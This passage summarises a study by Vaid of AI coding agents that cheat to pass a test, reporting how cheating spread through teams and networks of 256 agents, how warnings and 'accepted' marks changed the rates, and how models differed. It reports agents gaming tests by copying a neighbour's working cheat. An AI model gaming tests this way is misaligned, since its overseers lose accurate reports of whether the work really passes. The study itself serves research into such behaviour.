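In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated, even though the record showed that only one of six teammates had cheated and marked nothing as accepted. The majority formula would not have predicted this. An opinion has more influence when more agents hold it, but one working cheat is enough to show every agent how to pass the test. Vaid also considers a second explanation, that acceptance acts as permission. The experiments support both, since agents copied the cheat when it wasn't marked as accepted and copied the same cheat more often when it was.

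Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the first of two problems, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings. In the team experiments, 20% of agents cheated after a warning if the record hadn't yet marked the cheat as accepted, and 82% if it already had.

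These rates don't carry over to other models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that another team found the opposite ordering, with Claude Opus 4.7 copying cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. Vaid's experiment was too small to show whether network shape affects cheating, which reached 34% in networks with random links and 26% in networks where linked agents had neighbours in common.

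The rates didn't even carry over to the other programming problem. A third of the agents in the networks (3,055) worked on it, and none cheated. If the 2% figure includes these agents, part of the gap between 44% and 2% comes from the choice of problem, not the neighbours.
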